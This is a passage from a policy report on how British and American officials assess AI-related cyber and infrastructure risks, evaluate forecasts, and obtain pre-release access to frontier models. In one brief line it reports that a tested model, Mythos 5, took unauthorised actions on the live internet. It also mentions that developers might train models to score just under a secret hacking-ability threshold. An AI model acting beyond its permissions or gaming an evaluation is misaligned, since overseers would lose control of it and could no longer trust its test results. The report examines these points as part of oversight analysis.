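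At first, both dangers score 3 over a two-year window, although the constant one has a 2.0 per cent chance of happening in that time and the doubling one has a 3.0 per cent chance. Officials would notice that the second danger was growing only if they scored it again. If they did so every year, and the incident had not yet happened, they would get these results.

| Start of | Chance this year | Chance next year | Two-year chance | Likelihood score |
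|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 1% | 2% | 3.0% | 3 |
| Year 2 | 2% | 4% | 5.9% | 4 |
| Year 3 | 4% | 8% | 11.7% | 4 |
| Year 4 | 8% | 16% | 22.7% | 4 |
| Year 5 | 16% | 32% | 42.9% | 5 |

The score stays at 4 from the second year to the fourth, although the chance almost quadruples. Wide bands suit floods because their likelihood changes slowly and nobody can estimate it to the nearest per cent. For a fast-growing danger, planners need the underlying percentage and its trend as well as the score.

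The doubling is only an illustration. AISI's tests show some hacking abilities growing several-fold in two years, but the likelihood of a serious attack also depends on what attackers want and how well their targets are defended, which may not change at the same rate. Since 2025 officials have been able to update the classified assessment as often as the evidence requires, instead of periodically as before, which could help them catch a rising risk early. It is not public whether they do this for AI.

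Ministers have said little about how they model these risks. In February 2026, Narayan was asked how adequate his department had found risk modelling for frontier AI to be. He replied by describing AISI's purpose and its work with companies and the national security community (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). AISI's tests can help estimate capability, but the register's method also requires figures for intent and vulnerability.

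### What the United States has instead

Congress came closest to ordering an American ranking of national dangers in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which it passed in December 2022 as part of the annual defence bill. The act required the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to assess dangers that could set back civilisation worldwide. They had to get expert estimates of the risk over the next 30 years, separating likelihood from consequences where feasible.

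RAND, a research organisation that runs a research centre for the Department of Homeland Security, did the work and published its *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* in October 2024. The report covered six dangers: AI, nuclear war, severe pandemics, sudden and severe climate change, asteroid and comet impacts, and supervolcanoes. RAND concluded that the overall risk of global catastrophe had been growing and would probably keep growing over the next decade. It treated AI largely as something that could worsen other dangers, including nuclear war and pandemics. It also considered whether AI might destabilise governments, economies and infrastructure, or leave people without meaningful control over their future.

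The study goes further than the British register by listing AI as a separate danger and by using a 30-year horizon, which leaves room for systems that do not exist yet. But the evidence behind its six entries is very uneven. Astronomers can count asteroids and geologists can date eruptions, so both can estimate how often a disaster happens. Nobody has a comparable record for AI, so estimates of its danger depend mostly on expert judgement. The study is also too broad to help a mayor or a water company, because most emergencies that would overwhelm them fall far short of setting back civilisation.

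FEMA's National Risk Index compares US counties by their exposure to floods, tornadoes, earthquakes and other natural hazards, but it does not cover AI. In March 2025 President Trump ordered officials to develop a National Risk Register within 240 days that would quantify natural and malicious risks to the country's infrastructure. The deadline passed that November, and officials do not appear to have published the register. Americans have no official source that compares the likelihood of an AI-assisted attack on the power grid with that of a hurricane.

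The 2026 edition of the US intelligence agencies' Annual Threat Assessment calls China the most active and persistent cyber threat to American infrastructure networks and Russia a persistent and advanced one, according to WaterISAC's *The U.S. Intelligence Community’s 2026 Annual Threat Assessment Highlights an Increasingly Complex* (2026). WaterISAC, which shares security information among water companies, also highlighted the finding that ransomware gangs and other non-state groups were becoming more aggressive. Findings like these help readers judge intent, but they do not give the probability of a particular event within a particular period, so nobody can place them on the same scale as a flood.

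### Forecasts to 2025 and scenarios for 2030

Risk registers depend on forecasts, especially for malicious threats. The Government Office for Science, which advises British ministers, published two kinds of forward-looking report in October 2023, shortly before the Bletchley summit. One, *Safety and Security Risks of Generative Artificial Intelligence to 2025*, predicted that generative AI would mostly amplify existing dangers, though it would sharply increase the speed and scale of some. It also predicted that digital harms such as fraud and cyberattacks would be the most likely to appear and have the highest impact.

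The other paper described five possible worlds in 2030. In one, capable but unpredictable open models cause serious accidents and misuse. The other four are worlds where AI disrupts employment, where a wide range of AI tools feeds crime, where very advanced systems spread through the economy while people argue over whether they are safe, and where progress disappoints. The paper did not say which was most likely. A government can use these scenarios to check whether its plans would work in each world, though a scenario cannot turn out right or wrong by itself. By late 2026 the world in which AI disappoints looked the least plausible, and open models were already helping attackers.

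The NCSC makes more specific forecasts. Its January 2024 report, *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, covered the next two years. The agency thought AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks, mainly by improving existing methods. It expected AI to help attackers most with "social engineering", which means tricking people into giving up passwords or access, and novices to gain most from this help. It expected that finding software flaws and writing malicious code would still need human experts in the near term. The NCSC based all these forecasts on the assumption that there would be no significant breakthrough in transformative AI, and warned that one could change the outlook for malicious software and previously unknown flaws.

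Sixteen months later, the NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* shifted the emphasis to AI that finds and exploits software flaws, which it said would probably bring the most significant development. Its main judgements used terms from the intelligence yardstick, which have these numerical ranges.

| NCSC judgement in May 2025, for the period to 2027 | Term | Range |
|---|---|---|
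| AI makes parts of an intrusion more effective, so attacks become more frequent and intense | Almost certain | 95–100% |
| AI hacking tools spread to more states and other groups | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Critical systems become more vulnerable to advanced attackers, if defences do not improve | Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Attackers fully automate advanced attacks from start to finish | Unlikely | 25–35% |
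| Everyone has access to AI for cyber defence | Remote chance | 0–5% |

The agency also warned that technical surprise was likely.

### How the forecasts have fared

The prediction about software flaws has held up well. In May 2026, a month after Anthropic withheld its flaw-finding model Mythos, the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, warned that AI was speeding up the discovery of flaws so much that organisations could face a wave of urgent repairs (ThaiCERT, *National Cyber Security Centre warns that AI is accelerating vulnerability discovery*, 2026). The 2024 forecast had rated AI's help with malicious tools as minimal for organised crime groups and only a realistic possibility for the most capable states. That forecast covered a shorter period, so it was not necessarily wrong. But anyone still planning from it in 2026 would have spent too much on spotting fake emails and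 too little on fixing software.

AI tools spread quickly to more attackers. In November 2026 the NCSC reported a rise since September in attacks using autonomous AI tools that companies normally use to test their own defences. Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* reported that some of the attacks knocked services offline or breached systems, and that the attackers used cheap open models or bought access to other models from illegal resellers. Free testing tools, including Artex and Cairn, had appeared during the year. America's Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) gave a similar warning about the speed of such attacks.

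Those attacks were cruder than defenders might have expected from the 2025 forecast. The tools looked for systems exposed to the internet and tried lists of weak passwords, according to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*. They exploited years of neglected maintenance, and the NCSC said the flaws were not the known but unrepaired kind its forecast had stressed. The agency was right that AI would mostly improve familiar methods. But it put more weight on sophisticated flaw-finding than the autumn attacks justified, although sophisticated attackers are also better at avoiding notice.

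The NCSC's judgement that fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely is harder to assess. The autumn tools ran with little human help, but the NCSC described the attacks as uncomplicated, and its forecast concerned advanced ones. Reports that AI agents had attacked government bodies in three countries cast more doubt on its statement that skilled people would need to stay involved. The forecast still has a year to run. Even a clear case of a fully automated advanced attack would not prove the agency wrong, because "unlikely" means a 25 to 35 per cent chance, and such events should happen about three times in ten. Judging the NCSC's calibration would require collecting dozens of its forecasts and checking whether the "unlikely" ones came true about that often. The agency would also need to define "advanced" beforehand.

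The forecast that attacks would become more frequent should have been the easiest to check. The NCSC counts "nationally significant" incidents, meaning those that substantially affect national security, the economy or critical infrastructure.

| Year to the end of August | Nationally significant incidents | All incidents the NCSC handled or supported |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 89 | – |
| 2025 | 204 | 429 |
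| 2026 | 80 | 337 |

The figures for the first two years come from HSToday's *Cyberattacks Increase Over 50% in Past Year, UK Security Agency Says*, and those for 2026 from ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. Taken literally, the figures show that serious incidents more than doubled and then fell by 61 per cent, just as AI hacking tools improved.

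That fall probably reflects a change in how the NCSC defines or counts incidents. Richard Horne, the agency's chief executive, told its 2026 conference that it was still handling four nationally significant incidents a week, about the same rate as the previous October, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026). At that rate, the agency would handle about 208 a year and reach 80 in 20 weeks. Unless it publishes the older years on the new basis, the series cannot be used to confirm or refute the forecast. The 2026 count also stopped on 31 August, just before the rise that the agency reported in November, and press accounts of that rise mention several incidents without giving a total.

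Another weakness of such counts as evidence about AI is that international tension can raise them whatever happens to AI. Horne said in June that about three-quarters of the more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its suppliers in the year to May were believed to involve state-linked attackers, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. To isolate the effect of AI, investigators would have to record whether attackers used it in each incident and, if so, at which stage.

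The NCSC has since extended its forecasts to 2028. In June it thought attackers would probably use AI by then to exploit known flaws in old infrastructure technology on a large scale. In November Horne spoke of "a real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents, as quoted in Professional Security's *Comment on NCSC 'unprecedented' review* (2026). The agency also thinks someone will probably use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical British infrastructure by 2028, according to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*. This last prediction is the easiest to test because it specifies a type of attack, a type of target and a date. But investigators would have to establish that AI powered the malware, and they had yet to determine whether AI played any part in the November attack on the Department for Work and Pensions.

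## Assessing exposure sector by sector

Some organisations protect themselves from hackers much better than others. AISI tests how well AI models can hack a simulated company network. In December 2026, the NCSC's Peter Haigh noted that this network may be more secure than many live ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. To estimate harm, governments therefore have to examine power companies, banks and benefit offices as well as models. The United States tried to do this for all its critical infrastructure at once, while Britain mostly leaves it to each sector's regulator.

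### The American exercise of 2024

Federal policy divides critical infrastructure into 16 sectors, including energy, water, dams and financial services, and gives each at least one lead agency. Order 14110 gave the nine lead agencies 90 days to assess how using AI might endanger their sectors and what could reduce the danger. They had to report to the Department of Homeland Security by 29 January 2024 and every year after. They submitted 17 assessments, one for each sector and one for a subsector.

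In late 2023, CISA gave the agencies assessing each sector guidance and a template. The guidance covered three kinds of risk. Attackers might use AI against a plant, for instance to trick its staff into revealing how its security works. They might attack an AI system that the plant relies on. Or the system might malfunction because someone designed or installed it badly.

In *DHS Needs to Improve Risk Assessment Guidance for Critical Infrastructure Sectors* (2024), GAO then audited all 17 assessments. It checked how many included each of six activities from existing federal guidance.

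| Activity | Fully | Partly or not at all |
|---|---|---|
| Document the method | 15 | 2 partly |
| Identify uses of AI in the sector | 17 | 0 |
| Identify the risks: threats, vulnerabilities, likelihood and impact | 0 | 16 partly, 1 not at all |
| Evaluate the level of risk | 0 | 17 fell short |
| Identify remedies | 16 | 1 not at all |
| Match remedies to risks | 0 | 7 partly, 10 not at all |

The agencies could describe how their sectors used AI and list sensible precautions, such as backup systems and switches to shut down a compromised AI system. But only one assessment gave the likelihood of any risk. None fully met the third test, so even that one must have left out threats, vulnerabilities or impact. None gave the level of risk, by which GAO meant the likelihood of an event combined with the size of the harm. Without that, agencies could not say which dangers deserved attention first,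 and GAO thought this was partly why they had not matched remedies to risks.

GAO did not name the sectors that did badly, because the information might be sensitive. A water company therefore cannot tell from the audit whether its sector's assessment was the one that failed to identify risks.

The agencies blamed the 90-day deadline and a lack of data on AI in their sectors. Most had also followed the template, which did not include likelihood, level of risk or whether remedies matched the risks. The deadline and the template explain a good deal, but the lack of data is a weaker excuse because an agency that knows little can still give a wide range, as British officials did for a mass IT outage.

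CISA issued a better template in August 2024, with room for percentages or rankings, but GAO found that it still did not fully cover likelihood. GAO recommended that Homeland Security quickly fix the guidance and share it with every lead agency. The department agreed and set itself a deadline of 31 March 2025.

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 a few days before the second round of assessments was due. GAO still listed its recommendation as open in its February 2026 update. Homeland Security said it had paused the wider infrastructure security policy while the government reviewed it, and now expected to finish by 31 March 2027, two years late. The lead agencies still have a general legal duty to assess risks to their sectors.

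The US government has since put more effort into finding individual software flaws. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* describes Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse set up under Order 14409 and run by the Treasury, CISA and the Pentagon. AI developers and infrastructure companies can voluntarily report flaws that AI has found, and officials check the reports, remove duplicates and help distribute fixes. A power company can learn from this what to fix, but the clearinghouse does not estimate how many people would lose electricity if the company fixed a flaw too late.

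### A complete entry for one sector

Water shows what the missing numbers would add. The figures below are invented.

| Part of the entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Use | An AI system sets the chlorine dose at a plant serving 200,000 people |
| Failure | A faulty sensor misleads the system, which adds too little chlorine for several hours |
| Likelihood | 2 per cent a year |
| Loss | Some illness, five days of boiling tap water and $40 million in costs |
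| Remedy | A separate chlorine monitor that stops the flow, costing $150,000 a year and cutting the likelihood to 0.2 per cent |

The expected loss is 2 per cent of $40 million, or $800,000 a year. The monitor cuts this to $80,000, saving $720,000 a year, almost five times its cost. If the likelihood were 0.2 per cent to begin with and the monitor again cut it to a tenth, it would save $72,000 a year, less than half its cost. An assessor therefore needs to know the likelihood, as well as the use, the failure, the loss and the remedy, to decide whether to buy the monitor.

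A criminal who tampered with the same sensor would need a separate entry, with a likelihood that the agency revised as hacking tools improved.

### Britain's regulators

In February 2024 British ministers asked the main regulators to publish their approach to AI by the end of April. They wanted to know what risks AI posed in each field, whether the regulator had the skills to deal with them, and what it planned to do over the next year. The Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority, Ofcom, the data-protection regulator and others published plans. The plans followed shared principles, such as safety and fairness, but did not score risks on a common scale, so nobody could use them to compare the worst AI risk in broadcasting with the worst one in banking.

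The Bank of England has since developed its part of the work in some detail. In April 2025 its Financial Policy Committee, which looks for dangers to the financial system as a whole, chose four areas to watch:

- banks and insurers using AI for their main financial decisions
- traders using it in financial markets
- failures at the companies that supply AI services
- changes in the threat from cyberattacks.

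A year later the committee thought financial firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that threatened the whole system, according to *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* by Breeden (2026), the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability. The committee expected the risks to grow, perhaps rapidly, and asked for more work on AI agents in payments and markets.

The Bank also studies a danger that would exist even if no British bank used AI. Technology companies are borrowing more to build data centres, so a sharp fall in the value of AI companies could hurt their lenders as well as their shareholders. The Bank is also concerned about software companies whose products AI might replace, because private lenders are increasingly exposed to them.

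In *Artificial intelligence in financial services*, published on 20 January 2026, MPs on the Treasury Committee criticised the Bank, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Treasury for a "wait and see" approach. They wanted the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority to run AI-specific stress tests to prepare firms for a market shock caused by AI. They also wanted the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud companies as "critical third parties" by the end of 2026, which would let financial regulators oversee them directly.

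In replies that the committee published in April, all three rejected the description. They said that existing rules applied to AI and that they would intervene in proportion to the risk, as Financial Institutions News' *Regulators reject AI “wait and see” criticism* (2026) reported. Breeden cited the Bank's principles for managing models, its regular survey of AI use, its meetings with firms and two severe cyberattack scenarios from an industry group that the Bank co-chairs.

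That list is good evidence that the Bank was studying the problem. The MPs had a stronger case on the use of powers, because more than a year after the critical third parties regime began, the Treasury had not designated any company and officials were still gathering evidence. The two sides were closer on stress tests. Breeden agreed that they were valuable and said the Bank was developing AI scenarios to inform its broader testing, but she did not promise the separate test that the committee wanted. She also gave no probability for any of the four dangers, so the Bank's public account, like most of the American assessments, lacks such estimates.

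### Searching the government's own systems

A government can measure exposure more directly by looking for flaws in its own software. Two British pilots did this with frontier models, and found and fixed more than a thousand potential vulnerabilities. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre, which coordinates the government's response to cyber threats, describes the first pilot in *When AI Leaves the Lab*. It was a month of weekly hackathons across nine government organisations.

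Each team built its own tools. One passed code through six AI agents in turn, each challenging the previous one's conclusions, and a person then checked the results. Another ran ordinary scanning software first and gave the results to a model as leads. The teams made 407 findings and spent £13,000 on the models, about £32 per finding, excluding labour costs.

Some of the flaws were serious. One let an outsider post a specially written comment on a proposed software change and make the government's automated system run it as a program. The attacker might then have been able to steal passwords and approve further changes. The departments fixed all the critical weaknesses and found no sign that anyone had exploited them.

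The number of findings is harder to interpret, because departments already knew about some of the flaws and had other protections in place. The teams also searched only code that the government had already published, which goes through extensive checks first. A second phase will cover private code, where the problems may be worse. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a separate two-week project in which AISI used models to look for configuration errors in its own cloud systems.

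Officials also need to know how many flaws remain, and they could estimate this by giving the same code to two teams. Suppose one team finds 60 flaws and the other finds 50, with 30 found by both. The second team has found half of the flaws that the first team found. If it has also found about half of all the flaws in the code, there are about 100 in total. Together the teams have found 80, so about 20 remain. The estimate would be too low if both teams used the same model, because they would tend to miss the same flaws.

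### The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions

Less than two months after the government announced the results of the pilots, a cyber attack hit the department that pays Britain's pensions and benefits. According to LBC's *Universal Credit system back online after cyber attack*, the department makes about 2.5 million payments a day, worth £1.3 billion, and in August 8.4 million people were receiving Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit.

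The department detected the attack on 26 November 2026 and took its online services down as a precaution. The Korea Times' *UK's biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by cyberattack* (2026) reported that two days later the department confirmed someone had deliberately tried to gain unauthorised access to its systems. Regular payments continued. The Universal Credit website came back on 2 December, though people making new claims still had to prove their identity by phone or in person. State pension and child maintenance accounts came back online about a week after the attack, according to LBC's *State pensions and child maintenance back online after cyber attack on DWP*.

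The department had found no evidence that it had lost customers' data, but its *Temporary disruption to some DWP online services* described the investigation as still active. The government has not disclosed who the attackers were or what weakness they tried to exploit.

Burnham's suspicion that the attackers used AI is also unconfirmed. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* pointed out that the government has not identified any tools or methods. Some news reports still presented the suspicion as fact, including IT Pro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, which called the attack "AI-fuelled". According to the same article, the NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. That rise makes the suspicion plausible, but it cannot establish whether AI was used in this attack.

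The attack is a useful test of how officials estimate loss, whoever was behind it. Most of the visible disruption came from the department's own decision to switch services off. The decision may well have been right, but an assessment that considered only stolen data or money would have missed this disruption. An assessment should also have recorded what protected claimants. Work and Pensions Secretary Pat McFadden explained that the department clears payments several days in advance, according to Freedom Bunker's *Britain’s Benefits System Goes Dark After Hackers Hit The Welfare Department* (2026).

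The disruption also spread beyond the department. Northern Ireland runs its benefits on the same systems, so its online services went down too. Highland Council in Scotland cut off its access as a precaution. An official in Belfast who reviewed only locally run systems would have missed the most important system.

Outsiders cannot judge whether the pilots should have prevented the attack, because they do not know what the attackers exploited or whether the department took part in the pilots. Burnham has ordered an expert review of the department and a rapid assessment of cyber defences across government.

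### When many organisations share a supplier

Britain had another example of shared exposure that autumn. The Korea Times reported that several meat suppliers found their fridges had warmed up overnight after hackers attacked software used by supermarkets across Europe. A supplier could have secured its own buildings and computers and still lost its stock.

AI could create the same problem on a larger scale. Suppose 50 water companies each have the chlorine system from the earlier example, with a 2 per cent chance of failure a year. If the systems fail independently, an average of one will fail each year, and five or more will almost never fail in the same year. When one does fail, neighbouring companies can send water tankers.

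If all 50 companies instead use the same model, a single hidden fault could make them all fail together. The average is still one failure a year, but it now comes from a 2 per cent chance that all 50 will fail at once, leaving 10 million people without safe tap water and no neighbouring company able to help. Each company's entry is the same in both cases, so an official who added up the entries would get the same expected loss.

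Financial markets could have a similar problem without any fault. If many firms' trading agents sell when prices fall, each might be acting sensibly while together they make the fall worse. Testing each firm's agent separately would not show when this would happen. Breeden wrote that the Bank of England is working with foreign counterparts on simulations to find out when AI agents would behave this way.

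To find these dangers, officials have to ask which model and supplier each organisation uses and compare the answers across sectors. CISA began this in 2024 by analysing the American assessments together. In Britain, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority survey AI use in finance, and their industry forum is studying dependence on a few model suppliers. But the Treasury's power to designate critical suppliers exists to protect the financial system. If banks and hospitals relied on the same model, financial regulators could examine how its failure would affect payments but would have no duty to consider the effect on patients. According to IT Pro, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would extend security rules to data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT. This would cover some shared suppliers, but not necessarily a company that provides only the model.

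## Getting access to models before release

Somebody should find out what an AI model can do before a bank or a water company depends on it. The best time is before release, while the developer can still fix the model or hold it back. But until then the developer decides who may use it, so AISI and CAISI have to ask for access.

### What testers need

Testers need time because a model may fail at a task on one attempt and succeed on the next. Suppose a model can break into a certain network once in every 100 attempts. Testers who made ten attempts would miss that ability about 90 per cent of the time, and they would need about 300 attempts to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. If each attempt took five hours, 300 attempts would take one machine about two months, or 20 machines just over three days. More machines wouldn't speed up studies of uplift, though, because those depend on how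 fast human volunteers work.

Testers need a version of the model with its safeguards removed or reduced, because when a model refuses to help with an attack, they can't tell whether it could have helped. A criminal who later got around the safeguards would have access to an ability that nobody had measured. Testers also need the public version, to find out how hard the safeguards are to defeat.

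Technical detail helps testers interpret the results. If the developer trained the model on problems that appear in a test, a high score may reflect memory more than skill. AISI does not learn how companies train their leading models, so it has trouble ruling this out. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that outside testers will need more access as models become more sophisticated, partly to help developers find "jailbreaks", or ways of getting round safeguards.

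Finally, testers need a secure place to work. Officials cannot take nuclear secrets into an ordinary company office, and a company does not want its most valuable model stolen from a government server. The Congressional Research Service warned that collecting model details and cyber-threat data in federal systems could attract attackers.

### What the voluntary agreements supply

The US institute made its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, giving it access to each company's major new models before and after public release. According to the Congressional Research Service, the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and left out other frontier developers.

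CAISI's agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 filled part of that gap. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reported that the agreements allow testing in classified settings, and that developers supply versions with reduced safeguards. By then, CAISI had finished 40-odd evaluations, some of them of unreleased models. On paper, CAISI can get most of what a tester needs from five companies, but these do not include the Chinese developers behind many open-weight models. CAISI can test those models only after release, when anyone can download them.

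The AI Security Institute (AISI) has its own arrangements, which are also voluntary. Its *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes a team of specialists in attacking AI systems who look for weaknesses in companies' safeguards and help to repair them. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* records that Anthropic and OpenAI both published accounts of this work with AISI and CAISI in October 2025. A month earlier, AISI had highlighted the "deep system access" developers were giving.

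That September, Anthropic said government researchers had received its systems at several stages of development, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Access during development is much more useful than a copy delivered the week before launch, because the company still has time to change the safeguards and let the testers attack them again.

Companies benefit from giving testers early access because they get free help from people who are good at finding weaknesses in models, some of whom know things about weapons that no company is allowed to know. But a company can stop cooperating whenever its interests change, leaving the testers with no remedy.

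For a little over a year, until Trump revoked it, Order 14110 also gave the United States a limited compulsory route by requiring some companies to report safety-test results. The requirement depended on the amount of computation used in training, which a company can predict, so the company would know before training began whether it applied. The order gave officials the company's own results but did not entitle them to run tests themselves.

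### Executive Order 14409, step by step

The order Trump signed in June 2026 made a model's hacking ability the trigger for federal attention, replacing computation. Section 3 of the order sets out four steps.

| Step | Who takes it | What the text leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Write a classified benchmark of hacking ability and set a threshold | The Treasury, the NSA and CISA, consulting White House advisers and NIST | The threshold |
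| Decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model" | The NSA's director, consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology assistant, CISA and others in the Department of Defense | How long the decision may take |
| Give the government access to the model | The developer, if it agrees, for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners" | Any minimum period, and whether safeguards are removed |
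| Choose the trusted partners | The developer and the government together | The criteria |

The text gives NIST, CAISI's parent, a role in designing the benchmark but does not list it among those the NSA's director must consult about a particular model. The omission is strange because CAISI has probably tested more American frontier models than any other federal body. The director may still ask for CAISI's advice.

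The scheme depends on developers coming forward early. The access period applies only to covered models, and the NSA can't designate a model it doesn't know about. The order therefore lets developers ask for a decision while a model is still in development.

The 30 days are counted back from the release to trusted partners, which may come well before any public release. If a company planned to give a model to selected power companies on 1 September and to the public on 1 November, the government's access could begin on 2 August at the earliest. Officials would then have about one month before the power companies received the model and three months before the public did. The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer that offered two days would still be within the terms.

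Trump had abandoned an earlier draft that gave the government 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order*. A month is enough for an initial evaluation, like the nuclear one under the 2024 memorandum, but it is short if a model's abilities surprise the testers and they have to build new tests.

Early access is meant to give trusted partners a head start on attackers. A hospital group, for example, could use a powerful model to find flaws in its own software before criminals had a model as good. Another part of the order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as operators that might receive covered models where appropriate. Their weak defences mean they have much to gain, but also that they may be poor at protecting a dangerous model from theft.

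The section ends with a provision that it must not be read as creating a compulsory licence or clearance for new models. A developer can decline to take part, or take part and release the model regardless of what officials think of it. But the limit applies only to this section of the order. The administration used other powers to halt Anthropic's models the same month, and a company deciding whether to volunteer would presumably consider that.

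### The unpublished framework

The agencies had until 1 August to turn the order into a working scheme. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 4 August that, according to a White House official, they had met the deadline and were discussing what to do next. The tests are voluntary for developers and measure whether a model can carry out cyberattacks.

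Little else about the framework is public. CBS News (2026) reported that the White House had still not released it on 10 September. By then, organisations from the left and the right had jointly written to ask for it, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). Without the text, outsiders can't tell how many developers have joined, what version of a model they hand over, or what happens when testers find something alarming. In July, the Congressional Research Service had pointed out that a voluntary scheme would have gaps if major developers stayed out, the definition of a covered model was narrow, or the review was too short, but outsiders can't check whether any of these is the case.

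There is a good case for keeping the benchmark itself secret. Its tasks may contain working methods of attack, and publishing them would help the people the order is meant to stop. If the tasks were public, developers could also train a model to do well on them, or to score just under the threshold.

A secret test is also harder to correct. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both helps to set the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert able to catch a mistake. If the benchmark relied on an old kind of network that modern models handled badly, the NSA would miss a dangerous model, and neither the developer nor a university researcher would be able to say why.

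The group proposes that the Department of Defense appoint independent assessors from the federally funded research and development centres, which are research organisations that work mainly for the government. It names MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, among others. These centres have the secure buildings and specialists needed, and do not depend on money from AI developers. Officials with security clearance would still make the final decision. The group also asks NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners.

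This would make the centres independent of the companies but much less independent of the government. The centres already hold contracts with the Department of Defense, which includes the NSA, so they would be checking a customer's work. Their check would still be better than none, because technical specialists can spot a badly designed test whoever pays them. But it would add a stage to a framework that has little time to spare. The request for published criteria is easier to grant, because a list of the security measures a bank must have before it receives a covered model would reveal nothing about the benchmark.

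The order makes the scheme voluntary on the grounds that heavy regulation would stifle the innovation on which America's lead depends. Voluntary terms also let officials and companies change the arrangement without going back to Congress, which is useful while nobody yet knows what a good test looks like. Some legislators still want to make evaluation mandatory. The Congressional Research Service cites the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, a bill that would require evaluation of certain models before deployment.

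### The model that AISI did not get

Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 showed how much Britain depended on the companies' goodwill for early access to models. Anthropic released the model only to approved partners. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* summarises a Financial Times report that the company had not let AISI test it beforehand, although comparable American organisations had access. It was the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch.

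AISI had little reason to expect this. It had tested the first Mythos model in April, and in August it had reported that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test. *Anthropic İngiltere’ye kapıyı kapattı*, in the Turkish business daily Dünya, says Anthropic replied that the testers had deliberately removed the model's safeguards and given it internet access. Testers would want those conditions, but the episode shows that the results can be uncomfortable for the company that supplies the model.

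Anthropic declined to comment to the Financial Times and has given no public reason for the decision. The week before, it had said it was working with the US government to widen access at home and abroad as quickly as possible, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language account of the report. Dünya adds that only American organisations had access at that point and that the company gave no date for including others.

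Some British officials suspected that Washington had asked Anthropic to leave AISI out, though nobody had confirmed it. The Cabinet Office had already ordered an urgent assessment in August of how losing access to the newest models would affect Britain.

AISI still had some access to the technology, because Anthropic released a sister model, Claude Fable 5.1, more widely than Mythos. Dünya describes Fable as the same underlying model with stricter safeguards on hacking and biology. A tester with only Fable could study those safeguards but would struggle to learn what Mythos could do without them.

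The government was careful in public. The Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, asked Burnham about the report in the Commons, and the prime minister answered with general remarks about AI's risks and benefits, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. A Cabinet Office spokesperson said that AISI still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release the previous week.

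Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, thought that the US now treated its lead in AI as a security asset, and that any British strategy relying on AISI for more than two years was "unserious". Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the decision a "worrying precedent", partly because AISI has more capacity than CAISI. CAISI's budget is about an eighth of AISI's, so if American developers test only with CAISI, both countries will know less about the models.

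On 25 September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that AISI might not receive the next models from either company. This would be Anthropic's second refusal within a month. The report made it harder to see Anthropic's first refusal as one company's decision about one model.

Access had returned by 12 October, when Narayan announced that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models after work with developers and the US government, according to Tech.eu's *AI minister calls on AI frontier labs to ramp up safety* (2026). One of those models was Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* attributed the interruption to the Trump administration, which it said had blocked testing bodies outside the United States from accessing such models. That account makes the officials' suspicion about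 Mythos 5.1 more plausible but does not prove it. The government has not announced that AISI ever received that model.

If the magazine is right, AISI needs consent from both the developer and the White House, and a good relationship with Anthropic or OpenAI secures only the developer's. The European Union is in a similar position. Its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had to negotiate for months before it could begin testing Mythos 5 that September, and by then Mythos 5.1 was already out.

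### The clause in Britain's cyber bill

Campaigners such as Ed Newton-Rex concluded from the September episode that governments should make independent testing compulsory. The closest the British government has come to this is a clause in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates security rules for essential services.

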